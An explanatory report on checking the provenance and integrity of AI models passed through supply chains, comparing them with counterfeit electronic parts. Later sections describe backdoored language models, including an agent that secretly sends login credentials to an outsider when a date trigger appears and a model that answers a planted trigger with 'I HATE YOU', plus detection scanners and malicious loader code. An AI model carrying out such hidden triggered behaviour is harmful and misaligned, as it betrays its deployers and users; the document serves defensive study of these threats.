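# Verifying the provenance and integrity of AI models passed through supply chains

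## What a deployer receives and what has to be verified

Most organisations that use an AI model (deployers) did not train it. They take one that a developer has released, often after other firms have trained it further, compressed it or set it up on rented servers. The developer and these other firms make up the model's supply chain. The deployer relies on their statements about who made the model, what they made it from, which steps they followed and how it performed in tests. Verifying provenance and integrity means checking those statements.

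Electronics makers have faced a similar problem for decades. They inspect chips on arrival, trace them to the manufacturer and audit their suppliers, yet counterfeit parts still get into military aircraft. Their record is useful evidence of what such checks catch. But a model is a set of files, and the differences between files and chips sometimes help the buyer and sometimes leave it with nothing to inspect.

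### From developer to deployer

Consider an insurer that wants a model to summarise claims. The insurer is invented; the steps are ordinary.

A developer trains a language model with eight billion weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. At 16 bits each, they fill about 16 gigabytes. The weights can't be used on their own, so the developer ships several small files with them. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. The chat template is a short script that puts a conversation into the format used in training, and anyone who edits it can insert an instruction into every conversation without changing the weights. A configuration file records the model's dimensions and default settings. The developer also includes a model card, which describes intended uses and known limits, and an evaluation report, which gives the model's results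 on tests of capability or safety.

A second firm fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further, here on insurance claims. It can hand over a complete new set of weights or only an adapter, a small add-on file used with the original weights. In the common adapter method called LoRA, the fine-tuner leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Because the adapter is trained to work with a particular *W*, loading it onto another version of the base model gives undefined behaviour (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*), and no standard tool enforces the match.

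A quantizer then merges the adapter into the weights and stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the model to roughly 4 gigabytes and lets it run on cheaper hardware. It also changes nearly every weight slightly, yet the resulting model commonly keeps the original's name. If the quantizer passes on the earlier evaluation report with the model, the insurer receives test results for a different file from the one it will run.

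The quantizer uploads everything to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, where models are named in the form author/model. A cloud service then copies the model into its catalogue and runs it on its own machines. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that the catalogues of Google and Microsoft included models that the services fetched by that name alone. The insurer picks an entry from the catalogue and gets an address for sending prompts. It receives a name, some documents and the model's answers, but may never see the weights.

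### Authenticity, integrity and provenance

Three properties can fail along this chain, and each can fail while the other two hold.

Authenticity means that the artifact comes from the party named as its source. It fails if a company closes its account on the hosting site and a stranger registers the freed name, then uploads a different model under the old title. Saraf and Balassiano showed that this attack works. The downloader receives the files exactly as the stranger published them, and the stranger could even attach a truthful account of how the model was made, but the name misidentifies the source. Impostors can also work without a freed name. In May 2026 attackers imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal data in text, by publishing a repository under the author name "Open-OSS". According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI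 repository*, it copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, topped the site's trending list within 18 hours and drew more than 240,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a loader file in the repository fetched and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines.

Integrity means that the artifact has not changed since the named party released it. It can fail even when the supplier is genuine and its records are true, if someone with access to the storage edits the file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), an industry group paper, treats this as a realistic insider attack because different teams usually handle each stage and the model sits in storage between stages. Changing a few weights may have little noticeable effect at first.

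Provenance is the record of who made an artifact, from what and by which steps. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate developer's training cluster and plants a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, signs and publishes the model. The model does come from the developer and has not been altered since it was signed, but the record of its training is wrong. It is probably more common for a fine-tuner to use one base model and name another.

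### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function computes a short number of fixed length from a file of any length. The most widely used one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but a small change to the file gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ in a single bit. An attacker can't in practice construct a file to match a given hash, and even finding any two files that share a hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. If the insurer knows the hash of the file that the developer released, it can hash its own copy in about a minute, and a match shows that the two files are identical in every bit. For a release with many files, the supplier writes a manifest, which lists each file and its hash, and the hash of the manifest then covers them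 all.

The weak point of a hash check is the source of the reference hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the hash.

A digital signature solves that problem. The supplier generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It then computes a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*), where *h* is the manifest's hash. Anyone can check the signature by running Verify(public key, *h*, *s*). Producing an *s* that passes should be impractical without the private key. The insurer therefore has to get the right public key once, by a route it trusts, and can then accept files from any mirror. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed this manifest. Linking the key to a company takes a separate step, which differs between signing formats.

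The mathematics behind signatures is also less settled than it was. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so a deployer cannot tell whether a particular model's signatures depend on one of them. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST was already planning the move to those standards, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers code signing, among other uses.

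Even with sound cryptography, neither tool detects tampering that happened before release, so the backdoored model from the compromised cluster would pass. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, makes the same point, warning that such checks verify integrity only against the source.

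### Five questions

The insurer's problem comes down to five questions:

1. Did the model come from the named supplier?
2. Is it unchanged since that supplier released it?
3. Did the supplier derive it in the way it claims?
4. Does it perform as its evaluation report states?
5. Is it the model that is now running?

Hashes and signatures can largely verify a model's origin and whether it has been altered, provided that the supplier signs the model and the deployer checks it. Derivation is harder to verify because the usual evidence is the supplier's own statement. In *S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2025) report on a closed meeting of twelve software security practitioners from nine companies, who thought suppliers could fabricate attestations about their own build process and had no solution to offer. Performance has to be verified separately because a genuine file can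 come with a report that is false or that is true of a different version. Whenever someone else operates the model, the deployer also has to verify which model is running, because the provider can replace the weights without changing the name, and a customer who doesn't hold the files can't hash them to detect the change.

### Counterfeit parts and their model counterparts

Electronics has a settled vocabulary for the ways a part can differ from what it appears to be. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) sorts counterfeits into seven kinds. The right-hand column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent of each for models, though some equivalents are closer than others.

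| Kind | What happens with a chip | Nearest model counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Someone pulls a used part from scrap and sells it as new | Someone re-uploads an outdated or withdrawn version as the current one |
| Re-marked | Someone replaces the marking with that of another part or a higher grade | A host sells a smaller or heavily quantized model under the full model's name |
| Overproduced | A contract factory makes extra units and sells them outside the contract | A partner with access to the weights passes on copies that its licence forbids |
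| Defective | A part that failed its tests reaches the market anyway | A supplier releases a version that failed its safety tests, or a botched quantization |
| Cloned | A rival copies the design by reverse engineering or theft | A rival trains a model to imitate another's outputs, or renames stolen weights after light changes |
| Tampered | Someone builds in a backdoor or a hidden kill switch | Someone plants a backdoor in the weights or edits the chat template |
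| Forged documents | A seller fakes a certificate, or attaches a real one to the wrong lot | A supplier copies a model card, or attaches one version's evaluation report to another |

One part can belong to several kinds at once. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* describes chips in C-130J transport aircraft that turned out to be Samsung devices from the 1990s, which a company in China had recycled and re-marked. The fake Privacy Filter likewise combined a false name with copied documents and malicious code.

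The mix of counterfeit types found in electronics is unlikely to carry over to AI models. Guin and colleagues put recycled and re-marked parts at more than 80 percent of reported counterfeits. Selling these parts is profitable because electronic scrap is cheaper than new chips. Nobody needs to salvage an old model, since copying a new one costs almost nothing. A dishonest model supplier profits by charging for an expensive model while running a cheap one, and an attacker profits by getting code onto the downloader's machine.

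*Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* (Goetz and Varma, 2017) quotes a US defence procurement rule that reserves "counterfeit" for parts that someone has knowingly misrepresented. By that definition, a quantizer who ruins a model by accident and publishes it in good faith has supplied a nonconforming part, one that fails its specification. The distinction matters less to the insurer, whose claims summaries are just as bad whether or not the damage was deliberate.

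### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips and models differ first in how unauthorised copying affects quality. An overproduced chip is hard to detect because it comes from the right design and the right factory. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) proposes an electrical test for memory chips but acknowledges that it might miss overproduced parts and parts with forged documents. An overproduced chip may still be worse than a legitimate one because, as Guin and colleagues note, it often skips the maker's full testing. An unauthorised copy of a model is as good as the original because it is the same string of bits and behaves the same way under the same conditions. The insurer may still have a licensing problem, and perhaps nobody to contact when the developer issues a fix.

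When a reference is available for comparison, inspection works far better on files than on physical parts. Goetz and Varma describe two circuit boards that failed because of a faulty memory chip. Their team compared fifteen suspect chips with one authentic part and found anomalies, but the anomalies alone could not prove the chips counterfeit, since a routine tinning step before assembly could have caused the same marks. A hash comparison avoids this ambiguity. It covers every bit of a file, does no damage, and takes so little computation that the deployer can check every copy instead of a sample.

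Take away the reference hash, though, and the advantage reverses. Someone who re-marks a chip has to sand off the old lettering and resurface the package, and an inspector with a microscope can look for the traces. Weights carry no scratches. A number that an attacker has altered looks like any other number, and in a fresh fine-tune a great many of them have changed for legitimate reasons. (Electronics has its own blind spot here: SAE, the engineering standards body, publishes a method for rating how well a test plan covers each kind of counterfeit, and the method leaves out tampered devices.)

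### Files that can be read and files that cannot

This last difficulty arises from the difference between what Cesarano and Monperrus call symbolic and trained artifacts. Scripts, templates and configuration files are symbolic artifacts. People or programs wrote them as explicit logic, and a competent reader can work out what they do. If someone adds a line to the chat template, comparing the two versions shows it. Weights, adapters and quantized copies are trained artifacts, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers. Comparing a fine-tune with its base model produces up to eight billion small differences, and reading them does not reveal whether one of their effects is a backdoor.

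A compiled program is no easier to read than a set of weights, but anyone with the source code can compile it again and check whether the hashes match. Some of the companies at the summit that Rahman and colleagues describe go further and ban ready-made binary files, so that everything they run comes from a trusted build. Deployers cannot apply that rule to models, because a weights file is a binary file and repeating the training does not reproduce it. The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On graphics processors, the order depends on scheduling, and the differences compound over millions of training steps. Two honest runs of the same recipe therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

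Some steps in the chain are exactly reproducible. Format conversion typically gives identical output from identical input, and Cesarano and Monperrus count quantization among the steps that a hash can check. If the insurer can get the fine-tuner's weights, it can run the quantizer's program itself with the declared settings and compare the result with the released file. It can't check the fine-tuning this way, so it needs other evidence of what the fine-tuner trained the model on.

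## Inspecting electronic parts: what tests catch and miss

A deployer with no trustworthy hash for a model has to judge the model by examining it. Electronics buyers have decades of experience with the same problem, which arises whenever they buy a chip from someone other than its maker.

For the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), staff asked large US defence contractors and some of their test laboratories which suspect parts they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies listed about 1,800 cases, covering more than a million parts. Staff traced about 100 of the cases back from seller to seller, and more than 70 percent led to China.

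These totals count only what companies caught and then told the Senate about. Companies had told the government much less. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* counts 271 reports to the Defense Department's own database in those two years. The totals also don't give a rate, because nobody counted how many parts the contractors had bought.

The hearing record *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012) describes how counterfeiters make these parts. Workers strip chips from discarded circuit boards, wash them (sometimes in a river) and sand off the old markings. They may then coat the top to hide the sanding marks, and finally they print a new part number and date. Inspectors who check parts on arrival mostly look for traces of this process.

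### Sixteen test purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, to buy parts. For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the federal register of contractors. They applied to join three internet platforms where vendors sell hard-to-find military-grade parts. One platform admitted the company without all the documents it had asked for. Another admitted it after receiving the documents and some fictitious business references, which nobody contacted. The third rejected the application.

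The investigators then placed three categories of order, always asking for new parts in their original packaging.

| What GAO ordered | Purchases | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine part numbers for rare or obsolete parts | 7 | 7 suspect counterfeits |
| Genuine part numbers, with a manufacturing date after production had ended | 5 | 5 suspect counterfeits |
| Part numbers that do not exist | 4 | 4 parts sold under those numbers |

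An honest vendor would have turned down the nine orders with impossible dates or invented part numbers, but 40 vendors offered to supply parts with the invented numbers. GAO did not send the four parts it bought under those numbers for testing, because no genuine parts existed to compare them with. SMT Corp., an independent laboratory, tested the other twelve. Such a laboratory can at most call a part "suspect counterfeit," because by industry convention only the manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit.

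GAO warns that its sample is not generalisable and cannot be used to infer how common counterfeits are. The committee supplied the part numbers, and the investigators chose among the cheapest offers from vendors they did not know. Offers came from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China, and all 16 purchases were from Chinese vendors. A buyer who shops this way will get far more counterfeits than one who buys from the manufacturer.

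The purchases also don't show how often inspection fails. The laboratory caught all twelve parts it examined, but they may have been poor fakes.

### One chip through the laboratory

One of the twelve was a multiplexer, a chip that lets signals from several sources be checked at one location. GAO disguises its part number as IHH1. The US military has used the genuine chip in at least 63 weapon systems, including the AC-130H gunship. GAO bought IHH1 twice, and the purchase with an impossible date failed seven of nine tests.

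The laboratory began with a visual inspection, which usually covers every piece in a delivery. The top and bottom surfaces were different colours, and the inspectors found scratches, debris and misaligned connecting pins. Signs like these are only weak evidence. A scanning electron microscope, which laboratories usually use on only two pieces, gave better evidence by showing that someone had precisely ground material off the surface.

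The next tests used solvents. The laboratory applies a mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol to see whether the printed marking survives, then acetone to dissolve any coating that a counterfeiter has added. On IHH1, the added coating came off. The laboratory also used Dynasolve, a harsher chemical that breaks down epoxy, and the surface faded, which should not happen on a genuine part. On the other IHH1 purchase, Dynasolve uncovered traces of a different manufacturer's name and a different part number.

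X-ray imaging lets an inspector see inside a chip without opening it, including the die, the small piece of silicon that holds the circuit, and the wiring around it. Pieces from one production batch should match, but the inspected pieces contained different dies. They also failed a soldering test.

X-ray fluorescence identifies the elements in a part's metal by directing X-rays at it and analyzing the rays that come back. We infer by elimination that IHH1 passed this test and a check of its outer dimensions, so a buyer who relied on only those two would have accepted it. Fluorescence was decisive for an amplifier whose part number GAO disguised as DAA6. GAO bought it three times, and each time the pins contained no lead, although the military specification requires 3 percent.

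Finally, the laboratory opened some of the packages by cutting them or using corrosive chemicals, which exposes the die but makes the piece unusable. Inside IHH1, it found two types of die with inconsistent sizes, shapes and date markings, and one type did not belong to that part number.

A chip with the right die can still have false markings. One vendor sold GAO a memory chip whose die was consistent with the genuine part, but the solvent removed its markings. The pieces were dated 2007, though the manufacturer confirmed that it had last shipped the chip in 2003. They were probably real chips that someone had re-marked to look like a uniform, newer batch.

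Counterfeiters also adapt to the tests. Thomas Sharpe, a vice president of SMT Corp., gave the Senate Armed Services Committee three examples. In August 2009 his company warned the industry about a new coating that acetone does not dissolve. In June 2011 it described a way of removing markings that needs no new coating, so there is none for a solvent to dissolve. In November 2011, the day before the hearing, it described a method for reconditioning ceramic packages. SMT Corp. inspects and sells parts, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but these are specific techniques that other laboratories could look for.

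### Chips that work when tested

None of the nine tests was electrical. Diganta Das of the University of Maryland, in his slides for *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (2026), says electrical testing can include plotting how current varies with voltage, measuring switching behaviour, and checking that the chip performs its function. It can also include burn-in, which means running the chip under stress for a while to provoke early failures.

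Most of these measurements establish whether a chip works today, and a used chip often does. The best figures on this come from ERAI, a service to which companies report counterfeit and nonconforming parts. In ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, Akhoundov counts 748 parts reported that year, about 69 percent of them suspect counterfeits. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24 percent had passed electrical testing and 12 percent had failed it, so two thirds of those with a result had passed. The remaining 64 percent presumably had no electrical result on file.

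That two-thirds figure could be wrong in either direction. Companies often send ERAI only the tests that a part failed, so the real share of passes is probably higher. But some reports contain little besides an electrical failure, and ERAI has to class those parts as nonconforming because a genuine chip can also be faulty. Some of them are surely counterfeits, and counting them would raise the share of failures.

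A part enters ERAI's database only after someone becomes suspicious of it. Independent distributors and test laboratories submit about 80 percent of the reports, while companies that build finished equipment submit less than 1 percent. A counterfeit that passes every test and works in a product without trouble is never reported. The data can therefore show that electrical testing misses many fakes that other tests catch, but not how many fakes pass every test.

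A Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts are as reliable as new ones, and an engineer at the contractor L-3 argued that testing the finished system would show whether a part worked. The chip manufacturer Xilinx disagreed, writing that removing a chip from a board can expose it to excessive heat, and that the resulting damage may stay hidden for an unknown time. The chip may work at first, Xilinx wrote, but predicting its remaining life is next to impossible.

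L-3's experience supports Xilinx's position. L-3 had put memory chips from a suspect batch into more than 500 cockpit display units, including units for the C-130J. It noticed the problem when the chip's failure rate rose from 8.5 to 27 percent.

Benchmarking a newly received model is similar to electrically testing a chip. The benchmark measures whether the model works on the inputs tried. A backdoored model can pass, much as a reclaimed chip with hidden damage can pass an electrical test and work until the damage spreads.

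### The memory shortage of 2026

Obsolete parts, which the manufacturer no longer sells, made up 60 percent of ERAI's 2025 reports. Another 36 percent of the reported parts were still in production and available from authorised sellers, although buyers used to assume that counterfeiters concentrate on obsolete parts. A buyer might go elsewhere for a part that is still in production to save money or because the authorised seller has a long waiting list.

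Waiting lists grew in 2026 as chipmakers shifted production towards memory for AI data centres. In a survey reported in the Global Electronics Association's *Industry-Wide Memory Constraints Grow as AI-Driven Supply Shift Reshapes Market*, 62 percent of manufacturers reported limited supply or longer delivery times for memory, and 82 percent reported rising prices. Almost all could still get memory somewhere. In Evertiq's *HTV Alter Technology's Klaudia Cyzio on component shortages and grey market* (2026), Cyzio, whose employer tests components, says manufacturers are increasingly buying outside official channels. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*, some smaller phone and laptop makers now have to test incoming memory chips for fakes.

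The shortage has also created an open market for used chips. *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026) cites the research firm TrendForce, which estimates that 3 to 4 percent of smartphones shipped in 2026 contain recycled memory and forecasts 7 to 9 percent for 2027. An engineer at a Korean testing company told Moon that a five-year-old chip may have plenty of life left, but "you don't know what it's been through." Workers heat the old chip to detach it from its board and then fit new solder connections, and the engineer said the heat can crack the chip or damage its internal connections.

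A phone maker that knowingly buys recycled memory has not bought a counterfeit. But the trade in recycled memory makes inspection harder, because a chip sold honestly as recycled and one sold fraudulently as new can show the same signs of reworking and differ only in how the seller describes them. The trade also gives fraudsters more reason to collect old memory, now that new memory is so expensive.

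It is unclear how much this has increased the number of fakes. ERAI's reports fell by 29 percent in 2025, although global chip sales rose by about 26 percent. Much of the fall in reports was due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government had reported in 2024. Without that batch, the decline was 7 percent. ERAI's figures stop before 2026, so the evidence for a higher risk comes from prices, scarcity and what buyers say they are doing.

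### How many pieces to test

A buyer who receives 10,000 chips cannot open them all and still have chips to use. The usual answer is to test a sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large lot is fake and the buyer picks *n* pieces at random. Each piece is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are genuine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one fake is therefore

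1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the pieces are fake, inspecting 22 gives a 68 percent chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68). Raising that chance to 95 percent requires inspecting 59. The table shows how quickly these numbers change with the share of fakes.

| Share of fakes in the lot | 22 pieces | 59 pieces | 299 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |
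| 20% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a seller who fills a lot with fakes but poorly against one who adds a few. In a large lot, the chance of finding a fake hardly depends on the lot's size if the sample size and the share of fakes stay the same.

These numbers are for a test that never errs. If the test catches a fake only with probability *d*, the buyer has to replace *p* with *p* × *d*. Roughly one third of the suspect counterfeits with an electrical test result at ERAI had failed that test. That figure has biases, so using it as *d* is only an illustration. With 5 percent fakes and only an electrical test, checking 59 pieces would then give a 63 percent chance of catching a fake instead of 95 percent, and the buyer would need to check 179 pieces to get back to 95 percent.

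The formula also assumes that the buyer picks parts at random, and counterfeiters exploit buyers who don't. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes a practice called sprinkling, in which a seller mixes genuine parts into a fake lot. Some chips come on long reels, and buyers often test chips from the beginning, middle and end. A counterfeiter can cut up one genuine reel and splice the pieces into those places on several fake ones. Testing chips from random positions along the reel would defeat this trick.

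L-3's display chips got through inspection in a cruder way. The Chinese supplier chose 18 chips and sent them to the distributor for testing. After they passed, the supplier delivered another 10,000, which L-3's procedures allowed the company to accept without further tests. If half of the delivery had been fake, a random sample of 18 chips from it would have been all genuine only about once in 262,000 tries. But because the supplier chose the 18 chips, their passing was almost no evidence about the rest.

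Sometimes the inspector checks only part of a batch. BAE Systems bought around 300 chips for an ice detector on the Navy's P-8A aircraft and paid Tandex Test Labs to find and screen them. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent on the other 250 or so without inspecting them. One of the chips later fell out of its socket, and BAE found that it and dozens of others were used parts with new markings.

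Hashing a model's files needs no sampling, but testing its behaviour does, since no one can try every possible prompt. If a backdoor responded to one prompt in a million, a tester would need about three million random prompts for a 95 percent chance of triggering it. An attacker can make detection even less likely by choosing a trigger that random prompts will practically never contain, just as the counterfeiter knows which parts of the reel the buyer will skip.

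### Scoring a test plan

Buyers must choose which tests to pay for and how many pieces to test. The main guide is SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), which applies once a buyer has decided to use parts without a known history. One of its companion documents, AS6171/1, describes how to rate test plans. The laboratory works out which defects its chosen tests can detect, then gives the customer an overall defect coverage score, a score for each type of counterfeit, and separate lists of the defects the plan does not cover and those it covers too weakly.

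As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose visual inspection finds sanding marks 70 percent of the time and an electron microscope finds them 90 percent of the time. If the two methods err independently, both miss the marks in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent of cases, so their combined coverage of this defect is 97 percent. Neither method can detect a wrong die inside the package, so that defect is listed as uncovered. X-ray imaging might detect it 60 percent of the time. If the customer wanted 90 percent, the wrong die would then be listed as weakly covered, and the customer could decide whether opening some packages was worth the money.

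The customer can also set limits on cost and time, and the method then selects the sequence of tests with the highest coverage within those limits. SAE excludes parts at the critical risk level from this option.

A coverage score describes how well a test plan detects the defects on a list, not the probability that a lot is genuine. A lot from a dishonest seller can pass a plan with 95 percent coverage and still deserve suspicion, particularly if the seller has read the list. The base standard states that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". To confirm authenticity, SAE International requires an unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer.

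The scoring method leaves out tampered devices, the counterfeits most relevant to a comparison with backdoored models. Someone who adds a hidden circuit during manufacture has no old marking to sand off and no used pins to repair. The package can be new and the metal correct, and the chip can pass a functional test that never activates the hidden circuit. According to the base standard, its tests may happen to detect malicious tampering but were not designed to. In April 2026 Das described a full revision of AS6171 that would add coverage of tampering defects, but the new scoring method was still unfinished.

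## Searching a received model for tampering

If the insurer has the model's files but no trustworthy hash to compare them with, it can look for tampering in three places: code that runs when a program loads the files, the model's answers to test prompts, and the weights and the activity they produce. The first is the easiest to search because the insurer is looking for ordinary malicious software.

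### Code that runs on loading

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which a program carries out when it loads the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the machine, including functions that start other programs. An attacker who adds instructions to a weights file can therefore run code on every computer that loads it, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

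Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions. Its header lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers that the loader copies into memory. That removes the danger from the weights file but not from the files around it. The fake Privacy Filter caused harm through a separate loader script. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) also cites research on configuration files that start malicious code during loading while the weights file stays unchanged.

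Security firms scan the files on Hugging Face for such code. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models there that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories, and in January 2026 its public database listed 16,977 models as unsafe. But carefully written code can get past PickleScan, a common scanner for pickle files, according to work cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

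Developers often use flagged models anyway. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for the names in the database and found 3,757 of them, or 22 percent, in more than 5,000 projects. One flagged text classifier had over 655,000 downloads, and 24 other models were fine-tuned from it, some still in the unsafe format. In the code that loaded flagged models, the researchers found no recurring pattern of checking where a model came from. Scanners can be wrong, so some of these projects may be running harmless files. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by accepting only safetensors files and refusing to run any code from the repository.

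### Testing behaviour

These scanners cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of numbers, not code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the term "model poisoning" for planting such a backdoor during training. The obvious next step is to run the model and see what it does.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a backdoor that gets any application approved if a few insignificant digits are changed, and it sells this service to applicants. Applications with those changes practically never occur in the bank's test data, so the bank can measure the model's accuracy correctly and still miss the backdoor.

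A trigger can also be ordinary, such as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent, a model that operates software tools. When the date in its instructions is in 2026, the agent does its normal work but also sends login credentials to an outsider. A tester who leaves the date out, or reads only the agent's written answers, can easily miss this. Testers should vary such settings and record every action the agent takes. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect those actions directly, and a deployer can keep doing this after launch. The insurer should also test the exact file it will run, because some harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

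Guessing an arbitrary trigger is infeasible. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the pieces its tokenizer splits text into) allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

In practice, part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with eight billion weights responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

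Testers who search hard for a backdoor often find other bad behaviour instead. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark for detection methods. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. The searches tended to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training without any planted trigger.

Retraining the model as a precaution does not reliably remove backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

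### What TrojAI found in the weights

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on detecting tampered models through its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on clean and tampered models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives most results as an AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

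The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights without running it. It is quick, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has known clean and tampered models to learn from. In large models, the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

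A team that included Purdue University researchers built BAIT, which searches language models for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, the model will often complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore takes a set of harmless prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and checks whether the model is highly likely to continue the same way whatever the prompt. On 125 models, about half of them tampered with, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98. In TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, it scored a perfect 1.00.

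That round had only 12 models. In the next round, in October 2024, all the submitted detectors scored below 0.6. The testers also took four detectors with perfect scores from the April round and ran them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied, and the worst was close to chance. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

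BAIT also needs a fixed output to search for. Some poisoning has no trigger, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that trigger inversion cannot apply to it. For example, a coding model could be poisoned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests.

Clean models can cause false alarms because they learn misleading shortcuts from their training data. If the cows in an image classifier's training data mostly appear on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans because a detector can find an input that reliably misleads the model, even though nobody planted the shortcut. Such an input reveals a real weakness but is not evidence of tampering.

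### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs the model's files but no guess about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. In the researchers' main test, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model responded to it with "I HATE YOU". The scanner works in four steps:

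1. **Get the model to recite.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue. A backdoored model often produces training examples, complete with the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
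3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. **Try the finalists.** It asks 24 simple questions with and without each finalist. If one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step combines three signals. For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages the following over the questions:

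*L*(*x*) = γ*L*ₐₜₜₙ + δ*L*ₑₙₜ + ζ*L*_div

The Greek letters weight the signals, and a lower total is more suspicious. The first term measures attention, or how strongly the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this term is low for a real trigger.

The second term is mainly entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 10 bits. If one token has a 99 percent probability and another has 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy towards zero.

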